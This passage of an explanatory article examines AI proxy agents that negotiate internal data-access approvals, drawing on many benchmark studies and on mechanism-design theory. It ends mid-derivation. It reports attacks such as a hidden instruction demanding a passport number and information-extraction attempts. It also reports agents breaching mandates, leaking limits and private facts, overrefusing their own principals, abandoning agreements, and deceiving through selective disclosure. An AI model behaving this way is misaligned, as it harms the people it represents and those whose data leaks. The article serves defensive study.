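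Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and that the agents traded well with the information they had. If the same is true of approvals, a manager should use the briefing to give the proxy facts and limits. Advice on tactics seems to matter less. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the effect was not statistically significant, and buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. When Anthropic re-ran the book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

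凤凰网 reported that agents told to be tough did slightly better in the book swap, while some of the more cooperative ones knowingly accepted books their principals liked less so that everyone would get one. A privacy reviewer's proxy that gives ground so that everyone leaves with an agreement defeats the purpose of the review.

### Keeping to the limits

Liu tested how agents behave when their limits are explicit. Each of 17 models with downloadable weights negotiated 1,435 simulated disputes and sales, over matters such as refunds, hospital bills and second-hand goods. The instructions set a level the model could accept alone and a limit it must never cross, and told it to ask its principal before accepting anything in between. Some scenarios included documents that the model could share only with consent. A simple program played the principal and answered every question correctly and immediately,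 so asking used only one of the agent's ten turns.

Faithful success ranged from 6% for the weakest models to 75% for Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Depending on the model, agents settled inside the ask-first band or shared a protected document without approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. These percentages count all episodes, including those that required no approval, so the failure rate where approval was required must have been higher. Most models followed the outer limit better. Fourteen of the 17 crossed it in 5% of episodes or fewer, but only two missed approvals that rarely. An organisation that uses the ask-first band to bring the approver into the talks is therefore relying on the instruction that models were more likely to neglect.

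Agents also sometimes failed when the principal changed the limit during the negotiation. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightened it at the third turn. Of the agreements reached after such a change, 15% broke the new limit, and most of those would have met the old one. If a support manager lowers the ceiling from 18 months to 14 halfway through the talks, the proxy may still act on the old figure, because both are in the conversation.

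Software around the model can prevent much of this. Liu tested a code guard on one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. The guard, a program that checks each binding step against the mandate, removed nearly all unauthorised agreements. It did not check the agent's messages, so the agent kept disclosing what it should have kept private, and the rate of faithful success did not improve significantly. A written checklist of the duties made no significant difference either.

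For internal approvals, the guard is more useful than its effect on the overall score suggests. The months and the delivery date are numbers, so a company can have ordinary code check them against the current mandate before any acceptance takes effect. The code would look up the limit each time instead of relying on the proxy's memory. This works only if everyone treats the recorded step as the agreement. If the proxy writes to the analysts that 17 months "works for us", they may start planning around it even though the guard has recorded no consent. The company should tell both teams that a proxy's messages are not binding.

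Liu also wrote a rule-based agent, with no language model, that shared useful evidence, kept secrets and asked before settling inside the band. It reached 92% faithful success, higher than any of the 17 models. The comparison favors the rule-based agent somewhat, because Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were generated. Still, where the terms fit on a form, a company may not need a language model to decide whether to accept them.

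An instruction hidden in the other side's message, such as a fake compliance check that required a passport number, was the most damaging on average of the pressures Liu tested. It raised the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points compared with a cooperative opponent. False deadlines and invented policies had almost no effect. The result for deadlines is reassuring in a market, where salespeople rely on them, but a colleague's request often comes with long attachments in which a hidden instruction could go unnoticed.

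### Guarding the limit without refusing to help

A proxy can stay within its principal's limit and still reveal it to the other side. Liu found that agents in 16 of the 17 models disclosed the limit more often than they broke it, with disclosure rates from 2% to 80% of episodes. To measure the damage, Liu added one sentence stating the limit to the rule-based agent's messages. The agent's agreements had captured 70% of the available gain on average, but with that sentence they captured none, because the opponent offered exactly the limit and held to it. Liu programmed this opponent to exploit a disclosure fully, and real opponents may not go as far. Even so, in the analytics case, a message that the support team "can't go above 18 months" would invite a request for 18.

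The limit for automatic acceptance also needs to stay confidential. Agents disclosed it in up to 20% of episodes, and the simulated opponent took advantage. If the analysts learn that the proxy accepts 15 months without asking, they have no reason to offer 14.

Stricter instructions to keep secrets can make a proxy less useful to its own principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) introduces PrincipalBench, 75 tasks in which an agent represents one person while another questions and pressures it. The benchmark counts six kinds of failure. Five involve giving something away, such as revealing a private fact or giving in to an ultimatum. The sixth is refusing a reasonable request from the principal, such as summarising their own notes, and it prevents an agent from scoring perfectly by refusing everything.

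On the 36 core tasks, nine of the 13 models failed less than 20% of the time, and GLM-4.6 failed 46% of the time. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed 53.6% to 75.3% of the time, almost entirely because they refused too much, so a high failure rate on this benchmark does not mean that a model leaks secrets.

Li and Shi wrote seven rules for such agents after studying more than 50 failures. Some would suit an approver's mandate. One requires offers to stop short of the private limit, and another requires the agent to hold a fallback concession in reserve and keep its cap private. But the rules also required the agent to treat the other party as a stranger whose credentials prove nothing, and this sometimes made it suspicious of its own principal. In a separate set of 12 tasks, agents with the rules refused the principal's legitimate request nine times. A one-line label on each message,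 showing whether the agent was dealing with the principal or a third party, reduced the refusals to three. The label still worked when the other party tried to fake one. A company could attach such labels automatically from its login records.

Neither the rules nor further training achieved both low disclosure and low refusal. Models that already refused too much performed worse with the rules. When Liu gave the rules to Qwen3.5-9B, it breached fewer duties, but the share of episodes in which it reached agreement fell from 59% to 26%, and its faithful success fell by seven points.

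One kind of error is easier for an approver to correct than the other. If the support team's proxy refuses too readily, the analysts can complain to the manager, who can still consent. If the proxy reveals the team's limit, nobody can take the information back. An approver's proxy should therefore probably lean towards refusing, as long as requesters can reach the person behind it. If they can't, a good request may fail without the manager hearing of it.

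Qwen3.5-27B appears in both studies, with nearly opposite faults. Li and Shi classed it as refusing far too often, while Liu found that it agreed in 74% of episodes and revealed its principal's limit in 33%. The tasks were different, and Liu had switched off the model's extended reasoning. Even so, a company that had read only one of the papers would have prepared for only one of these faults.

Newer versions of a model do not always represent people better. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that training the previous version in business skills and resistance to hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonest behaviour. It removed that training, and the new model was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A company that upgrades its proxies could similarly fix one fault and introduce another.

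### Why agreements and satisfied principals prove little

The share of negotiations that end in agreement is the easiest figure for a company to collect, but it doesn't show how well an agent served its user. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as agents that booked meetings and bought products for a user, against another agent with opposing interests. The agents almost always booked the meeting or closed the purchase. The benchmark also scored how much of the available value each agent won for its user, from 0 for the other side's best acceptable outcome to 1 for the user's. In the purchases, all four models scored at or near zero.

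The same scale applies to the number of months in the analytics case. The analysts would accept 12 or more, and the support team 18 or fewer. A deal at 12 months scores 1 for the support team's proxy, one at 15 months scores 0.5, and one at 18 months scores 0. All three are agreements within the team's limit.

Microsoft's researchers also scored diligence, to tell whether a good result came from sound work or luck. They compared each step with what a competent advocate would have done, such as making a counter-offer or checking the calendar before replying. GPT-4.1 did badly on both outcome and diligence in 95% of purchases. The other three models bargained diligently but still got poor prices in roughly 90% of purchases. They did better at scheduling meetings, where Gemini 3 Flash combined a good outcome with a sound process in 90% of tasks. Instructions to consult every source and argue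 for the user helped most models, but not enough. GPT-5.4 gained the most, 0.21 for meetings and 0.12 for purchases.

Scheduling a meeting is more like seeking internal approval than making a purchase is, because the parties usually expect to deal with each other again. The better calendar scores are therefore mildly encouraging. But when the researchers instructed the other agent to manipulate or extract information, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused its meeting requests. Those models refused more often in the marketplace. The researchers suggest that hostile intent is harder to detect in a social setting. A request from a colleague's proxy would look as friendly as those meeting requests did.

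A high agreement rate is somewhat informative, since across Liu's 17 models, those that reached more agreements generally also had more faithful successes. It is a much weaker guide to any single deal, because 48% of the 13,755 agreements breached at least one duty, and even the best model breached one in 18% of its agreements. The agreement rate is also a flawed measure for approvals because the approver's proxy sometimes ought to refuse. Liu made 10% of the scenarios impossible to settle within the mandate, and a company that rewarded agreement would have counted every correct refusal in those scenarios as a failure.

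Asking principals whether they are happy doesn't solve the problem. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more on average, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These gaps were large because the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

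The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents at 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06. They also ranked their results from all four markets without knowing which model had represented them in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If they had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in three.

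An approver has even less evidence than these traders, who could compare four outcomes. The support manager sees only one package, so any satisfaction reflects its terms rather than how the proxies negotiated.

### Testing a proxy on the company's own requests

None of these experiments involved an internal approval. Developers have also released stronger models since the ones in these studies, so the percentages are better used as a guide to what can go wrong than as a forecast. A company can get more relevant numbers by replaying its own past requests. The approver writes a mandate, another agent plays the requester, and somebody checks the log against the mandate. The set should include requests that:

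- fall inside the ask-first band;
- have no acceptable settlement, so that the proxy should refuse;
- come with a change of mandate halfway through;
- contain a hidden instruction in an attachment.

It should also include a few ordinary questions from the approver, to see whether the proxy refuses its own principal.

Small tests can be misleading. If a proxy breaches its mandate in 10% of negotiations, 30 tests still have a 4% chance of showing no breach. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a company needs about 300 tests without a breach, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. The tests need to use different requests, because 300 rewordings of one request mostly test the same thing. That is a lot of work for a small team, and another reason to enforce the numerical limits in code and save the testing for what the proxy writes in its messages.

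The company should repeat the tests whenever the model changes. In both of Anthropic's markets, the model mattered more than the instructions, so a vendor's update can alter how the proxy bargains even if nobody has changed the mandate.

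## Handling information requests through proxies

A proxy's messages matter most when the request is for information, because they can reveal part of what the approver is meant to protect. If the support team's proxy mentions that a particular customer has threatened to sue, the analysts will know this even if the support manager later refuses the request.

The manager's signature covers the records but not what the proxies told each other while they settled the number of months, such as why the March records are incomplete or what a typical complaint looks like. These disclosures change the reversion outcome. At the start, a refusal would have left the analysts with only their monthly complaint totals. After a week of talks, it also leaves them with everything the support team's proxy has said.

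*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati et al., 2025) measured such disclosures in 200 simulated negotiations among three to seven agents. The agents were not instructed to attack each other, but each held private facts that affected the deal. They had ten rounds to agree on a proposal, and another model then judged which private facts a reader could infer from the conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 agents never reached agreement, yet they fully or partly revealed 36% of their private facts. GPT-5 agents revealed 35% and agreed in only 5% of cases. A person with a veto over the final deal would have protected very little, because the agents rarely reached one. By the second or third round, some models had already made many of their disclosures.

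Most of these disclosures were hints, and GPT-5 agents fully revealed only 10% of their private facts. The scenarios were also hard to settle without private information, so routine requests may expose less. But an earlier version of the benchmark, also called *MAGPIE* (2025), includes a case much like an internal approval, in which a team lead's agent asks another agent for computing time and reveals staffing constraints that could lead employees to complain.

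### When a flow of information is proper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gives the example of a patient who shares medical information with a doctor. The doctor would breach those norms by passing it to the patient's employer. Judging a flow therefore means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it describes, what kind it is and on what terms the sender shared it.

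Suppose a customer writes to a company's support team to say she missed a payment because she was in hospital. She expects the company to use her message to sort out her bill.

| What happens to the message | Does it fit the setting? |
|---|---|
| Support forwards it to billing, which corrects the bill | Yes, because she wrote for that purpose |
| Analysts receive a monthly count of complaints about late fees | Probably, because a large enough count describes nobody in particular |
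| Analysts receive the text without her name | Doubtful, because the purpose is new and the text may identify her |
| Analysts receive the text with her name, to predict whether she will leave | No, unless the company told customers to expect this |

The records also describe the support staff, including how quickly each person replied. Employees who wrote notes to help a customer may object if analysts use those notes to compare employees, and a reviewer who thinks only of customers could miss that objection.

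A rule that called all complaints confidential would stop the billing team from doing its job, so the reviewer's rules should specify the recipient and the purpose as well as the type of data. Contextual integrity doesn't settle every case, since reasonable people disagree about norms and a company's habits may be poor. The reviewer therefore has to decide which flows of information are proper.

### What the proxy may read

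A proxy can't reveal a fact it has never had access to. The support team's proxy can bargain over 12 or 15 months without opening a single complaint if it knows how many records there are, which fields they contain, where the gaps are and how busy the staff will be. Connecting it to the manager's mailbox would brief it quickly, but mailboxes mix useful facts with private ones. One email that Gomaa and colleagues wrote for their tests includes both a couple's wish for two or three bedrooms and the date of their fertility appointment.

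Tight access limits are harder to apply to the analysts' proxy, because its job is to find information that other people hold. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests how well agents do this job, using a benchmark called PeopleJoin. Its main part has 500 questions set in fictional organisations of 2 to 20 people, each holding a different document. An agent searches a vague staff directory, messages colleagues and assembles an answer. The best agent, running on GPT-4 Turbo, scored 54.8 out of 100. It scored 19.2 when it could use only its own user's documents, and 34.6 when it sent everyone the same question. Another language model played the colleagues, but in a check on 100 questions, scores were similar when a person took one of the roles.

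An agent's questions also reveal what its user is working on. Only about 61% of the people the best agent contacted were people it needed to ask, so the rest learned this for no benefit.

Some PeopleJoin questions required the agent to ask one colleague, learn that someone else had the information, and then ask that person. GPT-4 Turbo scored 38.0 on these, and current models would probably do better. This skill is a problem for approvers, because an agent that can find another source when a colleague doesn't know the answer can also do so when a colleague refuses. The analysts' proxy might collect much of what the analysts want by asking individual support employees' proxies, without any request reaching the privacy reviewer. The company should therefore attach the consent rule to the records, so that it applies whichever colleague the proxy asks.

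### What the proxy may say while negotiating

ConVerse tests what an agent reveals when the other side has a plausible reason to ask. The agent plans a trip, a home purchase or insurance for one of 12 fictional users, while a service provider's agent tries to extract private facts. ConVerse includes 611 such attempts. In travel planning, they succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also completed less of the plan. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95% of the plan, close to GPT-5's 97%, and leaked private facts in only 56% of attempts. Much of what GPT-5 disclosed was therefore probably unnecessary for the task.

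Gomaa and colleagues sorted the private facts by how closely they relate to the task. The second column gives an equivalent fact from the support request, and the last column shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 leaked each kind when arranging insurance.

| Kind of fact | Example for the support team's proxy | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, but only in general terms | A secret product launch that makes early delivery difficult | 94% |
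| Related to the task, but private | Which customers have threatened to sue | 83% |
| Unrelated to the task | An employee's sick leave | 58% |

The agent did worst on the facts it had to address. For those, the support manager can write a safe statement into the mandate, such as "delivery takes six weeks", that doesn't mention the launch.

A proxy that says too little causes other problems. Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CalBench*, had five agents with private calendars schedule a series of meetings, each with three participants, in 90 tasks. Agents could move existing appointments, but in half the tasks some were more costly to move than others. To measure lost privacy, the researchers assumed that an observer starts out 50% sure that any given slot is occupied. They then added up how far the observer's belief moved across all the slots:

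privacy loss = Σ |belief after the talks − 0.5|.

A program with fixed rules that sent the organiser the cost of every slot scheduled all the meetings. The most private fixed-rule program revealed nothing by this measure and scheduled fewer than half. Agents running on language models scheduled between 77% and 93%, depending on the model, and never revealed what an appointment was for. Nobody needed that information to find a time, which may be why these agents kept it private much more reliably than those in ConVerse.

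GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its calendar, but when costs varied it did worst at keeping them down and sharing them evenly. It mentioned its own costs or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its teammates couldn't take them into account. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less overall and shared the burden most evenly, so an agent can protect privacy and still be fair if it withholds the right things. In the support request, the proxy should be free to say that delivery in two weeks would take two people off the phones. Otherwise the analysts have no reason to accept a later date. Zou and colleagues assumed that agents report their costs truthfully, but a team that wants more time may not.

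### What needs consent

Permission to read a document doesn't include permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, argue that an agent needs separate authorisation each time information crosses a boundary. These crossings include reading a record, sending it to an outside service for processing, sharing a draft with another agent and delivering the result. If the privacy reviewer lets the analytics team study 15 months of complaints, the team's proxy still has no permission to upload them to an outside summarising tool.

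Consent can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a message may still be queued after someone withdraws approval for it, and that a saved copy can remain after the right to read the original ends. The company should record the data, recipient, purpose and end date of each consent, and have software check that record immediately before sending.

Jhamtani and colleagues suggest that a cautious user could confirm every message before the agent sends it. The best PeopleJoin agent exchanged about nine messages per question, so an approver with several requests a day would soon be confirming them by reflex. Consent for each kind of fact needs fewer interruptions. For the support request, the rules might be:

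| Information | What the support team's proxy may do |
|---|---|
| Months available, field names, known gaps | Tell the analysts' proxy |
| Staff time needed for faster delivery | Tell the analysts' proxy, in round numbers |
| New counts of complaints by topic | Ask the support manager first |
| A sample complaint, even without a name | Ask the manager and the privacy reviewer first |
| Names, account numbers, individual cases | Never read or send them |

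Analysts have a good reason to ask for a sample before they agree to anything, so the sample needs particular care. The support team can usually send invented complaints in the same format, so analysts can check whether the fields are useful without seeing a real customer's information.

### Harmless answers that add up

Suppose one colleague's proxy gives the analysts a list of customer numbers and complaints, and another colleague's proxy gives them a list of customer numbers and names. Neither list alone shows who complained, but anyone with both can match every complaint to a name. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) mathematically analyzes a similar problem in chains of agents. Even if each agent's output stays within a set limit on what it reveals about that agent's own secrets, the chain as a whole can reveal much more.

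*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios. Each scenario split data among several agents so that none could work out the sensitive fact alone, and another agent questioned them in turn. In an office example, the questioner combined answers about flights, payments, staff details and approvals. It learned that Jane Smith in marketing had flown to Honolulu on a company voucher, and which manager had approved the trip.

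The answering agents did much better when they shared a history of questions and answers and any one of them could block a reply.

| Model answering | Sensitive facts protected, agents working alone | With a shared history and a vote | Harmless tasks completed, agents working alone | With a shared history and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 87% | 69% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 90% | 66% | 70% |
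| GPT-5 | 71% | 88% | 64% | 66% |

Agents that instead tried to guess the questioner's intentions protected slightly more, but they also refused more harmless questions. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so a real requester would probably succeed less often. But analysts who ask ordinary questions over several months could collect the same pieces without a plan.

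Removing names from the records doesn't fully solve this. Suppose that 8,000 customers complained once each over 24 months, and that each record still shows the month, one of 20 regions and one of 10 price plans. That makes 4,800 possible combinations, with an average of fewer than two customers each. A colleague who knows a customer's region, plan and month of complaint could often pick out the record. If the support team replaced months with years and the 20 regions with four larger ones, there would be 80 combinations with an average of 100 customers each, though rare combinations could still have very few.

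The company should therefore keep one log of what each requesting team has learned from all proxies, and check new answers against it. The log should list kinds of facts, such as "complaint counts by region", because a log of the facts themselves would be another store of private data. The privacy reviewer should see the log before signing, because a release that is safe by itself may not be safe for a team that already holds the matching list.

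### What to filter before sending

A filter checks a message after the proxy has written it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, argue that the filter should consider the recipient as well as the content, because an agent permitted to know a fact can pass it to one that isn't. They ran 485 scenarios with different arrangements of agents. Without a filter, 96.7% of the protected information reached someone who shouldn't have had it. Removing every sensitive item the system detected cut this to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of permitted disclosures. A filter that checked whether each recipient had permission cut it to 29.3% and preserved 94.1% of permitted disclosures.

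Nearly all the remaining leaks came from information the filter failed to detect. Software can recognise account numbers by their fixed form, but a filter is more likely to miss a description such as "the bakery that keeps mentioning its lawyer", even though a colleague may know which customer that is.

In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) instead filtered data before the proxy read it. Their system replaces personal details with more general ones, such as "the Paris area" for a home address, so the agent never sees the originals. A second filter converts incoming messages into fixed fields, which leave no room for pressure or hidden instructions. On ConVerse's travel tasks, the first filter alone cut GPT-5's leaks from 88.5% to 29.3%, and both together cut them to 7.8%. The agent completed about as much of the plan as before.

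A simpler filter that either passed an item whole or blocked it let 67.3% of attempts succeed on a subset of the travel tasks, compared with 5.5% for the full system. Some of that difference is because the simpler system lacked the form for incoming messages. But deciding only whether an item is relevant isn't enough, because relevant items often contain too much detail.

Almost all the remaining leaks had one of two causes. Sometimes the agent gave the right kind of information too precisely, and sometimes a permitted field contained free text with private details. The second problem is likely in support records too, since customers can write anything in a box marked "reason for contact".

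Fixed fields work well for the terms of an internal request, such as months and dates, but less well for its purpose, because the privacy reviewer needs to read the analysts' own explanation of why they want the data. The request form should send that explanation directly to the reviewer, even if the reviewer's proxy sees only the fields.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

Training changes the proxy itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, built 10,298 examples in which an agent either has to protect its principal's private information or has to resist manipulation. For the first kind, another model read each reply during training and tried to work out the private facts. The reply earned a reward of

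*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*,

where *U* is the progress it made on the task and *L* is the share of private information the other model could recover, weighted by how damaging it was. Both run from 0 to 1.

Leakage from the small open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 37.0% to 5.6%, while its progress score rose from 58.1% to 62.8%. Two other small models also leaked less and made more progress. Instructions to think about loyalty were less reliable. They roughly halved Llama's leakage but had no effect on Marin 8B's, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with them (12.5%) than without them (11.3%).

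The reward formula suits a negotiator better than a privacy reviewer. A reply that completes the task and reveals everything earns 0.5, while a refusal that reveals nothing and makes no progress earns 0. A reviewer would usually prefer the refusal, but to rank it higher, the company would have to raise the penalty on *L* from 0.5 to more than 1.

| Safeguard | Information leaked, before and after | Work completed | What still leaks |
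|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to keep facts private (Juneja and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 56.0% → 50.7% of private facts | Agreements fell from 7.9% to 6.6% | Mostly hints |
| Training (Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B) | 37.0% → 5.6%, weighted by damage | Progress rose from 58.1% to 62.8% | Extra facts that nobody asked for |
| Message filter that checks the recipient (Ogundoyin and Ikram) | 96.7% → 29.3% of protected information | 94.1% of permitted disclosures survived | Facts the filter doesn't detect |
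| Access limited to generalised data (Abdelnabi and colleagues, GPT-5) | 88.5% → 29.3% of attempts | Plan completion rose from 96.6% to 98.8% | Details inside permitted fields |

The tests differ too much for the percentages to rank the safeguards, but instructions alone look weak. Even GPT-5, which responded best to them in MAGPIE, revealed 25% of its private facts, down from 35%. Access limits are the best starting point for the support team's proxy, because it can negotiate without reading complaints. The analysts' proxy has to search more widely, so it depends more on filters and on the rules attached to the records. Training is mostly up to the model's supplier. Huang and colleagues measured leakage one reply at a time, so their results don't show whether a trained proxy would reveal a secret piece by piece.

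A loyal proxy on the requester's side can also make the approver's job harder. Some of Huang and colleagues' examples involve an applicant facing a gatekeeper, much as the analysts face the privacy reviewer. The reviewer may need to know facts that would hurt the analysts' case, such as a plan to combine the complaints with sales data. The study left out cases where a rule requires disclosure, so it doesn't show whether a trained proxy would comply with such a rule. The company should list the facts that every requester must state, including earlier refusals, other data the team will combine with the records and everyone who will receive the results. A person on the requesting team should confirm those answers, because a proxy loyal to the team may leave out facts that hurt its case.

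## Choosing negotiation rules that reduce misrepresentation

A list of facts that every requester must state helps the privacy reviewer only if the answers are true. The analysts' proxy might gain from a false answer, and the support team's proxy might gain from exaggerating the work involved. A company can tell its proxies to be honest, and it can also choose negotiation rules under which proxies gain less from false statements.

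### Lies, selective truth, bluffs and errors

| Form | What the analysts' proxy might do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | State that nobody has refused the request before, although the reviewer refused it in March | The log of past refusals |
| Selective truth | Describe the study of why customers leave, but omit the plan to add sales data | A direct question, if somebody thinks of it |
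| Bluff about a limit | Insist that fewer than 18 months would be useless, when 12 would do | The team's own mandate |
| Honest error | Agree to 15 months, then file a request for 18 | Comparing the request with the messages |

Selective truth-telling is hard to police because every sentence passes a fact-check. *The Point of No Return* (2026) includes a test in which a language model answers a buyer's questions about a used car whose defects only the model knows. When the model deceives the buyer, it often does so through selective disclosure or evasive reassurance, without an outright lie.

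The support team's proxy should keep its ceiling of 18 months confidential, but it can do so without bluffing that the ceiling is 14. Buyers and sellers usually expect some bluffing and allow for it, but in an approval, a bluff can harm people outside the talks. For example, if a bluff convinces the privacy reviewer that 12 months of records would be useless, the reviewer may release 15 months of customers' complaints when 12 would have been enough.

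An agent's honest error can look like bad faith. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a limited stock of resources that each needed for private projects. Each agent could send up to five messages before they placed their orders separately. If the orders together exceeded the stock, neither agent earned anything. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with full information, but pairs of agents overdrew the stock in 15.7% of 2,880 rounds. An AI judge found an abandoned agreement in 41.7% of those failed rounds. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split appeared to forget it and worked out a new one when placing its order.

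The researchers then gave one pair of models full details of each other's projects before they talked. This cut mistaken beliefs about the other agent from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but barely reduced abandoned agreements, which fell from 14.8% to 13.8%. Some agents dropped the agreed plan after noticing a more rewarding one, so Yao and colleagues have not fully separated such lapses from deliberate defection. A company would also struggle to tell them apart, but it could prevent both by having software copy the agreed terms from the record into the final request.

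### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

In the early 1990s the computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin looked for rules that would leave software agents with no reason to lie, an idea they developed in their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994). Their *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, describes agents that each have jobs to do and can save work by exchanging some of them.

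Suppose the analysts and the support team both need files from two archives. It takes two days to open the customer archive and four days to open the billing archive. Copying files from an open archive takes no time. A team can also copy files for the other team, but only the files that team requests. Working alone, each team would need six days.

The proxies could use a rule that picks the division of jobs with the largest product of the two teams' savings. If both teams are honest, one opens the customer archive and saves four days, while the other opens the billing archive and saves two. A coin toss assigns the jobs, so each team works three days on average. The analysts can improve on that in two ways.

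- They can hide a task. If they don't mention that they need the customer archive, they appear to have only four days of work. Opening the billing archive would save them nothing, so the rule gives them the customer archive. They work two days for certain and copy their own files while they are there.
- They can invent a task, which Rosenschein and Zlotkin call a phantom. Suppose they claim to need a sealed part of the customer archive that takes six further days to open. The support team won't accept that job, because eight days is more than it would spend alone. The analysts therefore get the customer archive, work two days and never touch the sealed part.

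Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is a weighted draw in which one team does the whole job. The odds make both teams' expected savings equal, given the jobs they have declared. Honest teams face even odds and still work three days on average. If the analysts hide a task, their chance of doing everything falls to one in three. But when the support team wins the job, it doesn't copy the files the analysts never mentioned, and the analysts must spend two days opening the customer archive themselves. Their average is:

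(1/3 × 6) + (2/3 × 2) ≈ 3.3 days.

Claiming phantom work leaves the analysts worse off. They now appear to have 12 days of work, so they face a three-in-four chance of having to do everything. Even if they skip the sealed part, they can expect to work 4.5 days on average. There is also a one-in-four chance that the support team gets the job and discovers that the sealed part contains nothing to copy.

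A decoy is a false task that the team can make real if anyone asks. For example, the analysts might request a report that nobody needs but that they could specify in five minutes. Suppose that the analysts' jobs would take them six days, the support team's jobs would take four, and one team could do everything in seven. Because of the order in which the analysts process the files, the report would add nothing to their own work, but it would add two days to the combined job. With honest declarations, the draw gives the analysts 4.5 days of work on average and the support team 2.5. With the decoy, the support team's average rises by a day to 3.5. The analysts' average falls by less than two hours, to 4.3 days, since they skip the report whenever the job falls to them.

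Whether the draw removes the incentive to lie depends on how jobs combine. Write *c*(*X*) for the work needed to do a set of jobs *X*. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, proved results for two kinds of work:

1. If doing two sets of jobs together never takes more work than doing them separately, so that *c*(*X* ∪ *Y*) ≤ *c*(*X*) + *c*(*Y*), hiding a task never pays. A phantom may be exposed, so a severe enough penalty makes it unprofitable. A decoy can still pay.
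2. If, in addition, extra jobs never add more work to a large set than to a smaller set within it, no lie pays. In symbols, *c*(*Y* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*Y*) ≤ *c*(*X* ∪ *Z*) − *c*(*X*) whenever *Y* contains *X*.

The two archives satisfy both conditions. The unnecessary report violates the second, because it adds no time to the analysts' jobs but two days to the larger set.

The proofs assume two agents that care about average work, can calculate the work from the list of jobs, and carry out whatever they agree to. *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains* reaches similar results for larger groups with a different formula for sharing the savings. A company could use such rules to divide extraction and cleaning work between teams, though managers may dislike assigning a week of someone's time by lottery. It could not use them to decide whether customers' names leave the support team.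 Rosenschein and Zlotkin also found lying harder to prevent when one agent's actions affect another's, or when outcomes can be better or worse by degrees, and a negotiation over months of records has both features.

### Why voluntary bargaining rewards bluffing

Now suppose the privacy reviewer has already approved 12 months of records without names, and the support team only has to agree to prepare them in return for an internal charge. The records are worth *v* to the analysts, and preparing them costs the support team *c*. The company gains from having them prepared whenever *v* is greater than *c*, but only the analysts know *v* and only the support team knows *c*.

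Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can produce agreement in exactly the cases where *v* exceeds *c*, if these conditions hold:

- The two sides bargain over a single item that either changes hands or doesn't.
- Each side knows its own figure and regards the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a continuous range.
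- The two ranges overlap, so a worthwhile deal is possible but not certain.
- Both sides care about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose.
- Nobody else contributes money.

The theorem covers every procedure, however many rounds or messages it allows. In principle, a mediator could replace any procedure by asking both sides for their true figures and then bargaining for them exactly as they would have done. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could already have gained by bargaining differently. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no such mediator can secure every worthwhile deal.

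The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed a procedure that shows how much is lost to bluffing. Both sides write down a price at the same time. If the analysts' offer is at least as high as the support team's price, the deal goes ahead at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no deal. Suppose *v* and *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $10,000.

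Suppose that the support team asks for *s* = (2/3)*c* + 1/4. Its price is then equally likely to fall anywhere from 1/4 to 11/12. If the analysts raise their offer *b* slightly, they win a few more deals, each worth *v* − *b* to them, but they pay half of the increase on all the deals they would have won anyway. Their best offer balances the two:

*v* − *b* = (1/2)(*b* − 1/4), which gives *b* = (2/3)*v* + 1/12.

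The same reasoning for the support team leads back to the price assumed at the start, so neither side can do better by changing its approach. They reach agreement when:

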